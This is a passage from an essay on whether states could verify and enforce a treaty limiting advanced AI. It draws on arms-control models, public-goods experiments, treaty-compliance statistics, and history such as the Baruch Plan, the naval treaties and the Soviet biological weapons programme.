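The severity of the trade-off depends partly on what the treaty limits. A ban on producing fissile material, the explosive core of a nuclear weapon, requires visits to a few large plants, but a ban on turning that material into bombs could require visits to many military bases, because the work is small, quick and easy to disguise as ordinary explosives testing. The severity also depends on who runs the sites and how open the country is. Inspectors learn little of military value at civilian firms' sites in a country with a free press, and far more at army-run sites in a secretive one. By the same reasoning, a state under an AI treaty could more safely admit inspectors to a commercial data centre than to a military laboratory.

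States can try to escape the trade-off by giving access to a third party that reports only whether the inspected state is complying. This would solve the problem if everyone trusted the third party, but A may suspect that it will suppress evidence of cheating, and B may suspect that A's spies have joined it. Better satellites and other ways of watching from outside also help by reducing the need for visits. According to the Belfer Center's *Emerging Technology and the Transparency-Security Tradeoff in Arms Control*, a summary of a talk by Vaynman, new monitoring tools, including AI, may bring transparency but also pose greater threats to the security of the states they observe.

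### What the model leaves out

In the basic model only B can cheat, but in an AI treaty, the United States and China would each worry about the other cheating. Coe and Vaynman address this in an appendix where both states can arm. Their main results still hold, but the surplus must now be large enough to outweigh both states' temptation to cheat. If the trade-off is too severe for either state, they can't make a deal in which both refrain from arming. The more secretive government could therefore block an agreement that the other would accept.

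The model has only two states, so it can't show what would happen if a third country stayed outside the treaty or bought the inspectors' secrets. Both states in the model also know all the payoffs. Real governments would have to guess how much a secret AI project could gain and how quickly. A government that expects a sudden breakthrough would demand closer inspection than one that expects slow progress.

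Coe and Vaynman also assume that a successful arms programme becomes visible at once, because a state with a new weapon wants to reveal it to get better terms. That is plausible for a nuclear test, but a state that secretly built a superintelligence might prefer to use it before telling anyone. It would then have the new capability and still receive the rewards of the deal, and the formula would understate how closely its rivals needed to watch.

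Finally, A never receives a false alarm in the model. Coe and Vaynman say that a modest rate of false alarms wouldn't change their results much, but a higher rate would make a deal harder to sustain, because a state might be punished even if it complied. This could matter for AI if permitted computing work often looked like forbidden work.

### Attacking on suspicion

Poor detection may lead to war as well as the loss of a treaty. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, study power shifts that come from a state's own military investments. In their model, peace prevails if rivals can see these investments perfectly, because the threat of preventive war deters a state from arming. If the investments can stay hidden, a state may be tempted to arm secretly and present its rivals with a finished weapon. Its rivals know this, so they may attack without conclusive evidence that it has armed.

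Under an AI treaty, premise 4 could therefore lead to an attack, which would be worse than quiet hedging. A government that couldn't tell whether its rival had a secret project might bomb a data centre where nobody was doing anything forbidden.

In Debs and Monteiro's account, good information keeps the peace by making the threat of war effective, so peace still depends on force. Coe and Vaynman's result is more encouraging for a treaty without military enforcement, since A's response can be any costly measure that protects its position, including racing. They also argue that hidden arming leads to conflict only when A can't promise not to exploit inspections, because otherwise B would have no reason to hide. Debs and Monteiro doubt that inspectors could ever have proved that Iraq had no weapons programme, while Coe and Vaynman think it was possible.

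### Civilian and military uses

States have limited many weapons, even though nearly every weapon is related to some civilian technology. So the fact that AI has both civilian and military uses doesn't prove that governments can't control it, as many writers claim. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) identify two properties that determine when this kind of overlap causes trouble.

A technology is *distinguishable* if outsiders can easily tell its military uses from its civilian ones. This depends on its physical form, how people develop and deploy it, and how quickly they could convert it from one use to the other. A battleship doesn't look like a cargo ship, but many military drones look just like civilian ones. The harder it is to tell military and civilian uses apart, the more inspection a treaty needs.

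A technology is *integrated* if armed forces and the civilian economy use it widely. Inspectors who examine such a technology can also learn about many other weapons and products that rely on it or are in the same place. The more integrated a technology is, the more harm inspection can do, and the less monitoring B can tolerate. Distinguishability, by contrast, affects how much monitoring A needs.

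Vaynman and Volpe classified 24 weapons technologies. Some changed category over time, which makes 29 cases in all.

| | Narrow use | Wide use |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | 2 cases, including long-range missiles since 1970. Few obstacles to a treaty. | 16 cases, including warships and aircraft. States agreed limits but avoided or restricted inspections. |
| **Hard to tell apart** | 6 cases, including nuclear technology. States sometimes accepted intrusive inspections. | 5 cases, including cyber weapons and recent drones. Almost no treaties. |

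They call the bottom right-hand corner the "dead zone". Space technology moved into it during the Cold War. Early satellites did only a few jobs, which American intelligence could identify. By the 1970s, armed forces and businesses were using satellites for many purposes, and a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it.

The United States and the Soviet Union held several rounds of talks on banning anti-satellite weapons, all of which failed. In 1978 and 1979, Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to include the Space Shuttle, which the Americans regarded as civilian. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that nobody could verify a complete ban, and that trying to do so would require inspections that could reveal too much.

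Nuclear technology is at least as hard to classify from outside, since the same plant can enrich uranium for power stations or for bombs. But it has few uses, so a visit to a reactor reveals little about a country's tanks or aircraft. Vaynman and Volpe think this helps explain why governments admitted international inspectors.

The pattern fits the theory but doesn't prove that the technology decided the outcome. Vaynman and Volpe classified each case by judgement, and only two cases fall in the most favourable category. In some of the others, they couldn't separate the effect of the technology from political causes. They claim only that these two properties make treaties easier or harder, other things being equal.

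### Does AI belong in the dead zone?

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to end up there. Any sign that a system had a military purpose would probably lie deep in its code, so inspectors would need to see its inner workings. Governments would refuse to show them, because the same methods would be used in many weapons and commercial products. AI wasn't among the 24 technologies, so this is a forecast from the theory.

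The only treaty to emerge from the dead zone so far, the Biological Weapons Convention, has serious verification problems. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) compares these with the problems of verifying limits on military AI. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) goes further and calls it "structurally impossible" to restrict military AI while permitting civilian AI, because the two are the same technology put to different uses.

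Vaynman and Volpe suggest that governments could limit what states do with such technologies instead of what they possess. Other states can often observe an attack even if they can't inspect the system behind it. But Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that nobody can respond until the damage is done. That delay may be tolerable for a cyberattack, but a limit on use would be useless against a system whose first use gave its owner lasting dominance.

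These arguments concern treaties that restrict military AI and leave civilian AI alone. A treaty that stopped every training run above a certain size wouldn't have to distinguish between the two. Coe and Vaynman discuss a similar option from the years between the world wars, when governments could have banned all motor vehicles to keep armies from mechanising. Spies could have spotted a violation without any inspections, but the civilian economy would have lost its cars and lorries. A broad AI treaty would also make cheating easier to recognise, but civilians would lose whatever benefits the largest systems would have brought. Coe and Vaynman's model doesn't include this kind of loss.

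Katzke and Futerman apply Vaynman and Volpe's two properties to superintelligence. They agree that a treaty on AI in general is unlikely to succeed. But they think that outsiders could probably distinguish a project to build superintelligence from most civilian AI development, and that a system nobody has built yet can't be part of any country's economy. They also believe that states have strong reasons of their own to avoid the race, so a treaty could work even if its inspections balanced transparency and security imperfectly.

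No economy depends on a superintelligence today, but to confirm that a forbidden system doesn't exist, inspectors might still have to visit data centres that also hold company secrets and perhaps military work. According to *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), checking compliance with an AI agreement may require on-site inspections and access to code and data centres. The danger is that this access could expose everything else that runs on the same machines.

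Outsiders might also be unable to recognise the project. A company improving its commercial models and a government trying to build a superintelligence could use much the same chips, staff and methods. The clearest difference between them might be scale. If so, Katzke and Futerman's argument works best for a treaty that limits the size of training runs. It would work less well if a small project could succeed.

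Chemical weapons may be a closer parallel to AI than cyber weapons are. Armies use them for only a few purposes, while the chemical industry supplies much of the civilian economy. Vaynman and Volpe report that during negotiations for the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention, companies pressed for limits on inspections to protect their trade secrets. Governments still agreed to inspections. AI companies would have similar reasons to object, and their governments might also have military secrets to protect.

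A government will also accept more exposure if it fears the alternative more. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) judged that states were probably less willing to accept costly verification for AI than for nuclear weapons because AI security was a fairly low priority, though this might change as the risks became more pressing. Coe and Vaynman's model shows a similar pattern. In the hardest case, when conflict destroys 2, the deal fails if inspections add more than about 0.5 to A's value from conflict. When conflict destroys 4 because A expects less from it, that limit rises to about 2.5.

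## Experiments and statistics: does enforcement change behaviour?

Game theorists can work out when a state would gain by keeping its word. To see whether people and governments behave that way, researchers have run experiments that give volunteers a similar temptation to break theirs, and have compared what states did under the treaties they signed.

### Covenants and swords in the laboratory

*Covenants with and without a Sword* (Ostrom, Walker and Gardner, 1992) tested Hobbes's line about promises by comparing groups whose members could make agreements, groups whose members could punish one another, and groups whose members could do both. Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who studied how fishermen, farmers and villagers manage shared resources, reported the figures from this series of experiments in *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons* (1998).

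Each player received 10 or 25 tokens per round and could invest each token privately, for a fixed 5 cents, or in a common pool. A token in the pool could earn more, but the pool paid less per token as the group put more in, just as each boat catches less when too many work a fishery. The group earned the most if everyone held back, but each player could gain by putting in a little more. Players with 25 tokens could overuse the pool far more than players with 10.

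In the talking sessions, the players first played ten rounds in silence. After that, they met face to face before every round, then returned to their terminals and decided in private. They learned the group's total but not what each player had put in, so they could tell that somebody had cheated but not who. In the punishment sessions, they saw individual choices, and any player could pay 5 to 20 cents to fine another player 10 to 80 cents.

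| What players could do | Tokens per round | Share of the maximum return | Agreements broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither talk nor punish | 10 | 37% | |
| Neither talk nor punish | 25 | −3% | |
| Talk before every round | 10 | close to 100% | 5% |
| Talk before every round | 25 | 62% | 13% |
| Punish, but not talk | 25 | 39% before costs | |
| Talk once, then punish | 25 | 85%, or 69% after costs | |

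The players didn't behave as standard theory predicts. It predicts the same poor result in every version, because the game has a limited number of rounds, nobody enforces the promises, and a player who pays to punish a cheat shares the benefit with everyone else. Players with 10 tokens broke their agreements on only 19 of 368 occasions. The players who could talk had only verbal abuse to use against cheats, and a remark such as "some scumbucket is investing more than we agreed upon" often brought the offender back into line.

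Punishment without talk did much less. It raised returns modestly, but the fees and fines wiped out the gain. Some players who had been fined took revenge on those who had put little into the pool, because these were the most cooperative players and were suspected of imposing the fines. Punishment helped a little when the players had first agreed what it was for. A single discussion followed by punishment brought 69% after costs, against 62% for players who talked before every round but could not punish.

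Ostrom and her colleagues then recalled experienced players and let them write their own rules. Four of six groups agreed on how much to invest and on a level of fines, between 10 cents and a dollar. These four groups reached 93% of the maximum and broke their agreements 4% of the time. The two groups that made no such agreement reached 56%, with a defection rate of 42%. But the groups chose for themselves whether to adopt fines, so the four that did may have been more cooperative to begin with, and six groups are too few to tell.

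Later work gives less support for punishment. *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance* (Cason and Gangadharan, 2016) also used a shared resource and found that agreements raised cooperation even without punishment. Letting players punish one another did not raise cooperation, whether or not they could also make agreements.

Ostrom's players also responded to cheating differently from the states in the repeated game, which race forever after one breach. The players complained, fined the cheat, sometimes too heavily, and carried on. Forgiving so quickly ought to weaken deterrence, yet most players went on keeping their promises.

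### When the group faces a catastrophe

In those experiments the worst outcome was a poor return, but Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, gave players a disaster to avoid together. The players almost always cooperated if they knew exactly how much the group had to contribute to prevent it, even when they were unsure how bad it would be. When they were unsure how much was needed, cooperation collapsed.

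Barrett and Dannenberg went on to test how much uncertainty about the threshold a group could tolerate in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) describe the design in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*. Each of ten players got €31 and could contribute up to ten chips costing €0.10 each and up to ten costing €1 each. Every chip contributed paid €0.05 to each player, whoever bought it. If the group's total fell short of the threshold, every player lost €15. The players announced non-binding pledges, then decided once how much to contribute.

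Doubt about the threshold changes a player's incentive to contribute. Suppose the threshold is exactly 150 chips and the group will reach it only if one last player buys an expensive chip. Not buying it would save that player €1 and cost €15.05. If the threshold could instead be anywhere from 100 to 200, one missing chip raises the chance of disaster by only about one percentage point. That costs the player 15 cents on average, plus the 5 cents the chip would have paid. The player is therefore better off keeping the euro, even though the chip would have been worth about €2 to the group.

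| Threshold | Expected cost to a player of withholding one €1 chip | Groups that avoided disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15.05 | 80% |
| 145 to 155 | about €1.55 | 40% |
| 140 to 160 | about €0.80 | 0% |
| 135 to 165 | about €0.55 | 0% |
| 100 to 200 | about €0.20 | 0% |

The ten groups in each row began to succeed roughly where withholding a chip cost more than the euro it saved. Even so, most groups failed in the 145 to 155 case. Buying an expensive chip does little good if too few others buy theirs, so the players were in something like the assurance game, in which restraint makes sense for each player only if they trust the others.

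Hurlstone and colleagues tested whether better information could help a group that had started badly. They recruited 240 people on an Australian campus and put them in groups of six. Each player had $40 and ten rounds in which to contribute. If a group's contributions fell short of a threshold, its members lost 90% of whatever they had left. Some groups knew the threshold was $120, and others knew only that it lay between $0 and $240. Halfway through, the experimenters unexpectedly told some of the uncertain groups that the range had narrowed. Narrowing it to $84 to $156 didn't help. When it narrowed to $108 to $132, players cooperated more and groups missed the threshold less often, though not reliably so.

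Uncertainty about the threshold also weakened promises. Hurlstone and colleagues note that, across these experiments, players who know the threshold propose, pledge and pay about the same amounts, while players who don't know it pledge less than they propose and pay less than they pledged.

A bad start can be hard to undo. Hurlstone and colleagues recount an experiment by Tavoni and others in which the software made three poor players contribute the maximum for three rounds while three rich players gave nothing. Once the players could choose, they kept to that pattern. Groups that could exchange pledges did much better, because the rich players promised to make up the difference and the poor players believed them. The country leading in AI may be in the rich players' position when a treaty begins, and its rivals would want to hear early what it intended to give up.

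These results weaken the hope that fear of superintelligence alone would hold a treaty together. Nobody can say which training run would be fatal, so a government that allows itself one more adds a little to the danger and may expect to keep the whole benefit. Negotiators could set an exact limit on computing power, but governments would still suspect that the real danger threshold was some way above it.

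However, a fairly small penalty would have changed the incentive in the experiment. With the threshold anywhere from 100 to 200, a player gains about 80 cents by withholding an expensive chip, so a fine of slightly more than that would remove the gain if it were certain to be imposed. Barrett drew a similar lesson from the 2012 experiment. Science 2.0, a science news site, quotes him as advising negotiators to consider alternatives such as trade restrictions or technology standards.

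### From students to states

Unlike a historian, an experimenter can decide which groups may talk or punish, so when those groups do better, the reason is unlikely to be that they were more trustworthy from the start. Experiments are enough to refute the general claim that people never keep costly promises without an outside enforcer, because many participants keep them even when they could cheat anonymously for money.

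This result falls well short of showing that governments would keep their word. The players risked only a few dollars, and embarrassment seems to have done a good deal to keep them honest. A head of government answers to generals, voters and companies, and may leave office before the consequences of breaking a treaty arrive. Leaders are also used to harsh insults, so embarrassment would probably restrain them less.

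The fines also differ from penalties under a treaty. Once a player paid the fee, the experimenters deducted the fine and the target could not refuse to pay, whereas a country with nuclear weapons might refuse. The experiments therefore count against premise 5 on whether anyone would be willing to punish cheats, since players paid to do so, but they don't test whether the punishment would work. Players also found out about overuse within a round, while a state's secret AI programme might stay hidden for two years.

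### The managerial school

Treaty records cover real governments with a great deal at stake, and at first glance they are reassuring. The legal scholars Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued in the 1990s that states generally comply with their agreements and that threats of punishment contribute little to this. Other scholars reached similar conclusions, and critics called the group the managerial school.

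*Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) sets out the Chayeses' position before attacking it. The Chayeses thought that most breaches come from vague treaty language, governments' limited capacity to do what they promised, or social and economic changes that governments couldn't control. They therefore saw a breach as "a problem to be solved by mutual consultation and analysis", and recommended better procedures for settling disputes, technical and financial help, and above all transparency. A state that expects others to discover its cheating expects to gain less from it, and the Chayeses thought this would deter cheating whether or not anyone planned to impose sanctions.

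The managerialists also had practical objections to punishment. One violation may not be worth responding to. Breaking the treaty in retaliation hurts the states that have kept it, and may not hurt the offender enough to change its behaviour. Only major powers can impose sanctions on their own, and sanctions work best on weak and poor countries, so they look illegitimate as a general method of enforcement. This last point resembles premise 5, but the Chayeses were more optimistic. They thought that treaties mostly operated without sanctions and worked no worse as a result.

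### How much the treaty asked for

Downs and colleagues accepted that compliance is high and enforcement rare, but disputed that this shows enforcement is unnecessary. They gave the example of a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has harmed the district's orchestras. She attends fifteen concerts there and fifteen in a district that made no cuts, hears few mistakes in either, and concludes that rehearsals are useless. But orchestras choose what they play, and those with less time to rehearse may have switched to easier pieces.

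States choose their treaties in the same way, and seldom spend years negotiating one they expect everybody to break. To compare treaties fairly, researchers need to measure how hard each one is to keep. Downs and colleagues proposed *depth*, which is how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Since nobody can observe what they would have done, researchers must estimate it from what states were doing when they signed, or from the trend up to then.

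A model of tariffs shows why deeper agreements should be harder to sustain. Without an agreement, two countries would each charge 100% on imports. Deeper cuts bring each country larger gains, but the gain from cheating rises faster. If each values the next period at 0.95 of the present one, the threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to sustain a 5% cut. Deeper cuts need longer retaliation, and even permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%. Beyond that, the parties would need some penalty in addition to losing the deal. An AI treaty might well exceed such a limit if it required governments to give up what they believed to be a decisive weapon.

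If the managerialists are right, states should often agree to large changes without providing for enforcement, whereas Downs and colleagues would expect most unenforced treaties to require little change.

Many of their examples do look shallow. The interim agreement from the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) froze land-based missile launchers at the numbers the two sides already had or were building. SALT II left room for their nuclear weapons to increase by 50 to 70%. Most of the reductions in ozone-damaging gases came before states ratified the Montreal Protocol, which limited those gases.

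In trade, by contrast, governments strengthened enforcement as they cut barriers more deeply. Under the old General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the losing party could veto a ruling, and members used sanctions only once. When they set up the World Trade Organization in the 1990s, they removed the veto and made authorisation of retaliation automatic.

Downs and colleagues also denied that violations are mostly innocent. They described the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s as the most ambitious arms agreement ever made and the one with the worst compliance problems. Its drafters left terms such as "naval base" undefined, which gave Japan some room to argue about fortifications. But vague wording can't explain why several navies built ships well over the tonnage they had announced or agreed, or why Japan often broke the rules in secret.

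Their argument is weakest on the treaties from the end of the Cold War. They accept that the ban on intermediate-range missiles and START, which cut strategic warheads by about 40%, look deep and had no provisions for enforcement. They reply that the Soviet political system no longer exists, so its earlier behaviour is a poor guide to what Russia would have done without the treaties. This has some merit, but the missile treaty dates from 1987, four years before the Soviet Union ended, and a theory is hard to test if its defenders can set aside its most important counterexamples in this way. Their more careful general claim is that deep agreements with little enforcement clearly exist, but many prospective ones would need more.

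### Fifty environmental agreements

*Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation* (Downs 1998) classifies, by their enforcement provisions, the 50 multilateral environmental agreements on a United Nations register that were in force and that the United States had signed. Thirty-five had no enforcement provisions or mentioned only non-binding arbitration. Five were too vague to classify, and ten specified sanctions, fines or enforcement through domestic law.

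They then scored each agreement for enforcement and for depth. The two scores were strongly correlated, at 0.74 on a scale where 0 means no straight-line relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Chance alone would very rarely produce a correlation this strong.

The figure is harder to interpret. This time Downs measured depth by how much states' behaviour had changed since they signed, not how much the treaty required. Strong enforcement might have caused the larger changes. Governments that meant to make large changes anyway might have been happy to accept strong enforcement. Or they might have refused to make large changes until they could be sure that others would too, which is closer to what Downs believes. Because 35 of the 50 agreements had next to no enforcement, the figure also depends heavily on a small number of agreements. Downs calls the depth measure crude and asks readers to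 treat the data sceptically.

He also answers the objection that states rarely punish one another for breaking treaties. A threat that works doesn't have to be carried out, so rare punishment is as consistent with an effective deterrent as with an irrelevant one. Private settlements also prove little, because the threat of enforcement may have prompted them, just as the prospect of a trial may lead a defendant to accept a plea bargain.

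Governments sometimes want enforcement to be weak. Downs suggests that the members of the GATT kept its penalties low because each expected to need to break the rules occasionally, for instance in a severe recession, when industries that compete with imports would demand protection. They wanted penalties high enough to prevent frequent cheating but low enough that they could still break the rules when they needed to. Negotiators of an AI treaty might want weak penalties for the same reason, but although an occasional breach does little harm to free trade, a single breach could be enough for an AI programme to succeed.

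Among the same 50 agreements, Downs found 14 that had started with as many members as possible and soft obligations, and seven that had started small, with much stronger enforcement. The typical small, strict agreement had achieved significantly more, even after he allowed for size, while nearly a third of the broad, soft ones seemed to have achieved nothing. Some scholars favour starting broad and soft in the hope that states will come to accept stricter obligations, but the strict agreements also gained members, growing by an average of 308%. Downs warns that starting small won't always work in security, where the states left outside may be the ones that matter. An AI treaty without China or the United States would have this problem.

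### Who signs, and why it matters

All of these comparisons suffer from the selection problem. Suppose 50 states have no interest in some policy and another 50 intend to pursue it. The first 50 sign a treaty banning it and the others stay out. Every member will comply and the outsiders will pursue the policy, but the treaty will have changed no state's behaviour.

Beth Simmons and Jana von Stein argued over a real case in the *American Political Science Review*. Members of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) that accept Article VIII of its rules promise not to restrict payments for current transactions such as imports. Simmons reported in 2000 that governments tended to keep this promise if other countries in their region did. She thought they were protecting their reputations, and that market competition did more than IMF pressure to make them comply.

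Von Stein replied in 2005 that the conditions that lead a government to accept Article VIII may also explain why it complies. Researchers can adjust for income or trade, but not easily for a finance minister's private intentions. She used a statistical method designed to allow for such hidden differences and found that the legal commitment itself had little effect. Compliance depended more on which states accepted the commitment than on any constraint it imposed.

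Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied the same year that a treaty can both attract states already inclined to comply and change their behaviour. They objected that von Stein's method relied on strong assumptions about the data. When they compared signatories with similar non-signatories, the commitment still seemed to affect behaviour. But this kind of matching can only use recorded characteristics, so it can't rule out that signatories already privately intended to comply. Selection probably explains some of the good record on Article VIII, though estimates of how much depend on the method used.

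The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty raises the same doubt, because most of its members never seriously tried to build a bomb. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu, in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), tried to adjust for the greater likelihood that states with little interest in nuclear weapons would ratify. They still found that states that ratified were less likely to pursue the weapons. This is better evidence than a high compliance rate, and it concerns a weapon that governments have strong reasons to want. But the treaty let five powers keep their arsenals, and the states it restrained were mostly weaker. Some of them also had a nuclear-armed ally.

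The broadest survey is more discouraging. Steven Hoffman and colleagues, in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022), reviewed 224 studies and pooled the results of 82 of the better ones. Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. In the other fields, including security, the environment and human rights, enforcement mechanisms were the only feature of treaty design that seemed able to improve results. Selection affects this finding too, since governments decide which treaties to enforce. An average over such different subjects is also a rough guide to any single treaty.

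Downs's earlier work suggests one reason why trade deals might be easier to enforce. If a country breaks a trade deal, the others can shut it out of their markets. If it breaks a pollution treaty, it still benefits from the cleaner air that the others' cuts produce, and as the membership grows, each member has less reason to punish it. Protection from a dangerous AI would be shared in the same way. Downs's remedy is to link the treaty to something the others can withhold, such as trade.

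### Where the experiments and the treaties agree

In both the experiments and the statistics, enforcement matters more as the temptation to break an agreement grows. Players with 10 tokens needed only talk to cooperate, while those with 25 broke their word more than twice as often. States keep many shallow agreements, which require little change in their behaviour, without penalties, but have tended to add penalties when they wanted deeper ones. A treaty that stopped the leading AI programmes would be very deep on any reasonable measure, so the high average rate of compliance with treaties is little evidence that states would keep it.

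Premise 5 is weaker than its supporters suggest, at least outside the case of great powers. Students paid to fine strangers, and governments wrote specific sanctions or other enforcement into a fifth of the environmental agreements. None of these penalties was military. The evidence hardly bears on Premise 2, because no player could take the pool permanently by cheating in one round, and no government could become strong enough to ignore retaliation by breaking a tariff agreement.

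## Treaties between great powers: what was kept and what was broken

Few of the agreements in those statistics required a great power to give up a weapon it badly wanted. Some arms treaties did, and nobody could force their strongest members to comply. These treaties are the closest precedents for an AI treaty.

### The Baruch Plan

In early 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, a State Department committee under Dean Acheson proposed controlling them through an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic energy, starting with the uranium mines. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, the drafters left out enforcement because they didn't want to suggest that they mistrusted the Soviet Union.

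President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan at the United Nations, and Baruch insisted on adding penalties. In his speech of 14 June (Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*, 1946), he said nobody would have faith in a simple promise not to make bombs. Governments would agree in advance on penalties for offences such as possessing a bomb, separating bomb material or seizing one of the authority's plants. No permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect an offender. Baruch thought there would be no time for debate, since a country that seized a plant might have a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret.

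The plan also made cheating easier to recognise. Only the authority could lawfully run a dangerous plant, so any such plant run by anyone else would be a violation, whatever its stated purpose. The authority would also spread its plants and stockpiles around the world, so if one government seized those on its own soil, those in other countries would remain out of its hands.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that states first ban and give up atomic weapons, and only then discuss how to check compliance. This reversed the American order, in which the United States would dispose of its bombs only after the controls and penalties were working. Gromyko also refused to weaken the veto. Under either plan, one side had to carry out its part first and trust the other to follow, as in Hobbes's example of the two enemies.

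Another problem with the American stages was that an early step was a survey of Soviet resources, with nothing comparable from the Americans at that point (Zaidi and Dafoe, *International Control of Powerful Technology*, 2021). The United States could have learned what it wanted to know and then abandoned the plan. Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, complained that the Soviet Union held only two cards, its uranium reserves and the state of its research, and that Washington wanted to see both before deciding whether to play.

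At the end of December, ten of the twelve members of the UN commission voted for a report containing Baruch's proposals. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan then needed approval from the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had the veto that Baruch wanted to remove.

Stalin would probably have refused any version of the Baruch Plan. According to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, he had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented the plan. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up the bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his either. Stalin did approve a Soviet proposal for permanent international inspection in November 1946, but one of his delegation's scientific advisers had just warned that the Soviet Union seemed to oppose all verification. A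 former French adviser recalled in the IAEA Bulletin (1986) that a 1947 Soviet proposal closely resembled the later Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

American support was also weak. The army was demobilising, and officials saw the bomb as their answer to Soviet troops in Europe. Many expected the American monopoly to last for years. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, wrote in 1948 that comparing Soviet industry with American industry was like comparing an oxcart with an automobile. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

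Acheson and the journalist Walter Lippmann both thought the argument over the veto missed the point. If a great power broke the treaty, cooperation at the United Nations would collapse anyway, and the other signatories would be free to respond as they liked, even by going to war. Abolishing the veto would have permitted them to punish a great power without making them willing to do so, so it would not have affected premise 5.

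Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better diplomacy would have saved the Baruch Plan, because any inspections thorough enough to satisfy the United States would have seemed to the Soviet Union like a threat to its survival. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of the lessons writers on AI draw from nuclear history, finds that they tend to treat the plan's failure as a warning. One of the studies it covers concludes that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to make American nuclear dominance permanent. A country behind in AI could likewise suspect that a treaty freezing development was meant to keep its rival ahead. But states never adopted the Baruch Plan, so we can't tell from it whether they would have kept it.

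### Counting battleships

Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy limited the size, guns and total tonnage of their large warships. Japan accepted six tons for every ten allowed to Britain or the United States. The London treaty of 1930 extended the limits. Neither treaty provided for inspections.

The parties didn't think they needed inspections, because a battleship took years to build, usually in an open yard where spies and journalists could see it. Coe and Vaynman quote a 1932 paper in which the British Admiralty wrote that there could be "no real doubt as to the facts" about the number of ships or the size of their guns. Spies couldn't detect a small excess in tonnage, but the Admiralty accepted this because spies would notice a large one.

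Some navies took advantage of this, but the cheating that Downs and colleagues described did not set off a general arms race. The limits held down the building of large warships until the mid-1930s. The treaties ended mainly because Japan, by then under more militarist leaders, changed its mind and openly gave notice that it was leaving.

The same powers never agreed to limit their armies and air forces. Conscription gave a country trained reserves who would not appear in a count of serving soldiers, and factories that made airliners could switch to making bombers. Inspectors could have kept track of both. The victors of the First World War had supervised German disarmament under the Treaty of Versailles, and the British and French both thought the system worked.

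Britain refused to accept such inspectors itself. Its military stocks had run down, and the First Lord of the Admiralty feared exposing the "bareness of the cupboard". Coe and Vaynman show that ministers worried about revealing this weakness to allies as well as enemies. Britain had promised to help defend France against Germany, and if the French saw how little Britain had, they would stop believing the promise. The Americans had similar fears about Japanese inspectors in the Philippines. Both cases are examples of the transparency–security trade-off.

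Versailles is also the one treaty in this group that the victors could enforce with troops, because they had an army on the Rhine. Germany still evaded it. The treaty forbade Germany to have chemical weapons, but in the 1920s German units practised with them at Tomka, a Soviet test site near the Volga (Zilinskas, 2016, *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*). The Soviet Union had not signed the treaty, and Allied inspectors had no right to inspect the site. A state could evade an AI treaty in the same way if a non-member lent it a data centre.

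### The Biological Weapons Convention

On 25 November 1969, the United States announced it was ending its offensive biological weapons programme, and it destroyed its stocks over the next few years. Britain, which had already given up its own programme, proposed a treaty to ban these weapons everywhere. The British draft included on-site inspections and a ban on research, but American and Soviet negotiators removed both.

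The resulting Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975. Its members promised not to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire, keep or transfer biological weapons. The treaty gave nobody the right to inspect a suspicious laboratory. A member that suspected another of breaking this promise could complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto any action.

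The Soviet government had decided to break the treaty before signing it. Leitenberg's testimony to the US Congress, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014), dates the decision to the end of 1971, when the Communist Party's Central Committee approved a huge expansion of the country's existing programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation set up after the treaty was signed. By the late 1980s Biopreparat also controlled the country's vaccine production, which gave it an innocent explanation for its laboratories and fermenters.

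Between 40 and 50 research, development and production sites took part in the Soviet biological weapons program, along with a test range on an island in the Aral Sea. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who left for the United States in 1992, similarly describes more than forty sites across Russia and Kazakhstan in his book *Biohazard*. At least seven or eight plants were ready for wartime production, and together they could have begun making thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of an order. By 1990 the Soviet military had tested 13 agents and the means to deliver them.

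The scientists also tried to genetically engineer germs that resisted antibiotics and defeated vaccines, though the stockpile in 1990 still consisted of ordinary strains. The military planned to deliver them from medium bombers, which could reach Europe and China but no part of the United States except Alaska. The Soviet Union therefore ran the largest biological weapons programme in history for a limited military gain. A state may cheat even when it doesn't expect anything like the decisive advantage in premise 2.

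#### How the programme came to light

Western governments had clues that the Soviet Union was violating the Biological Weapons Convention. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and without a right to inspect, nobody outside the country could prove otherwise.

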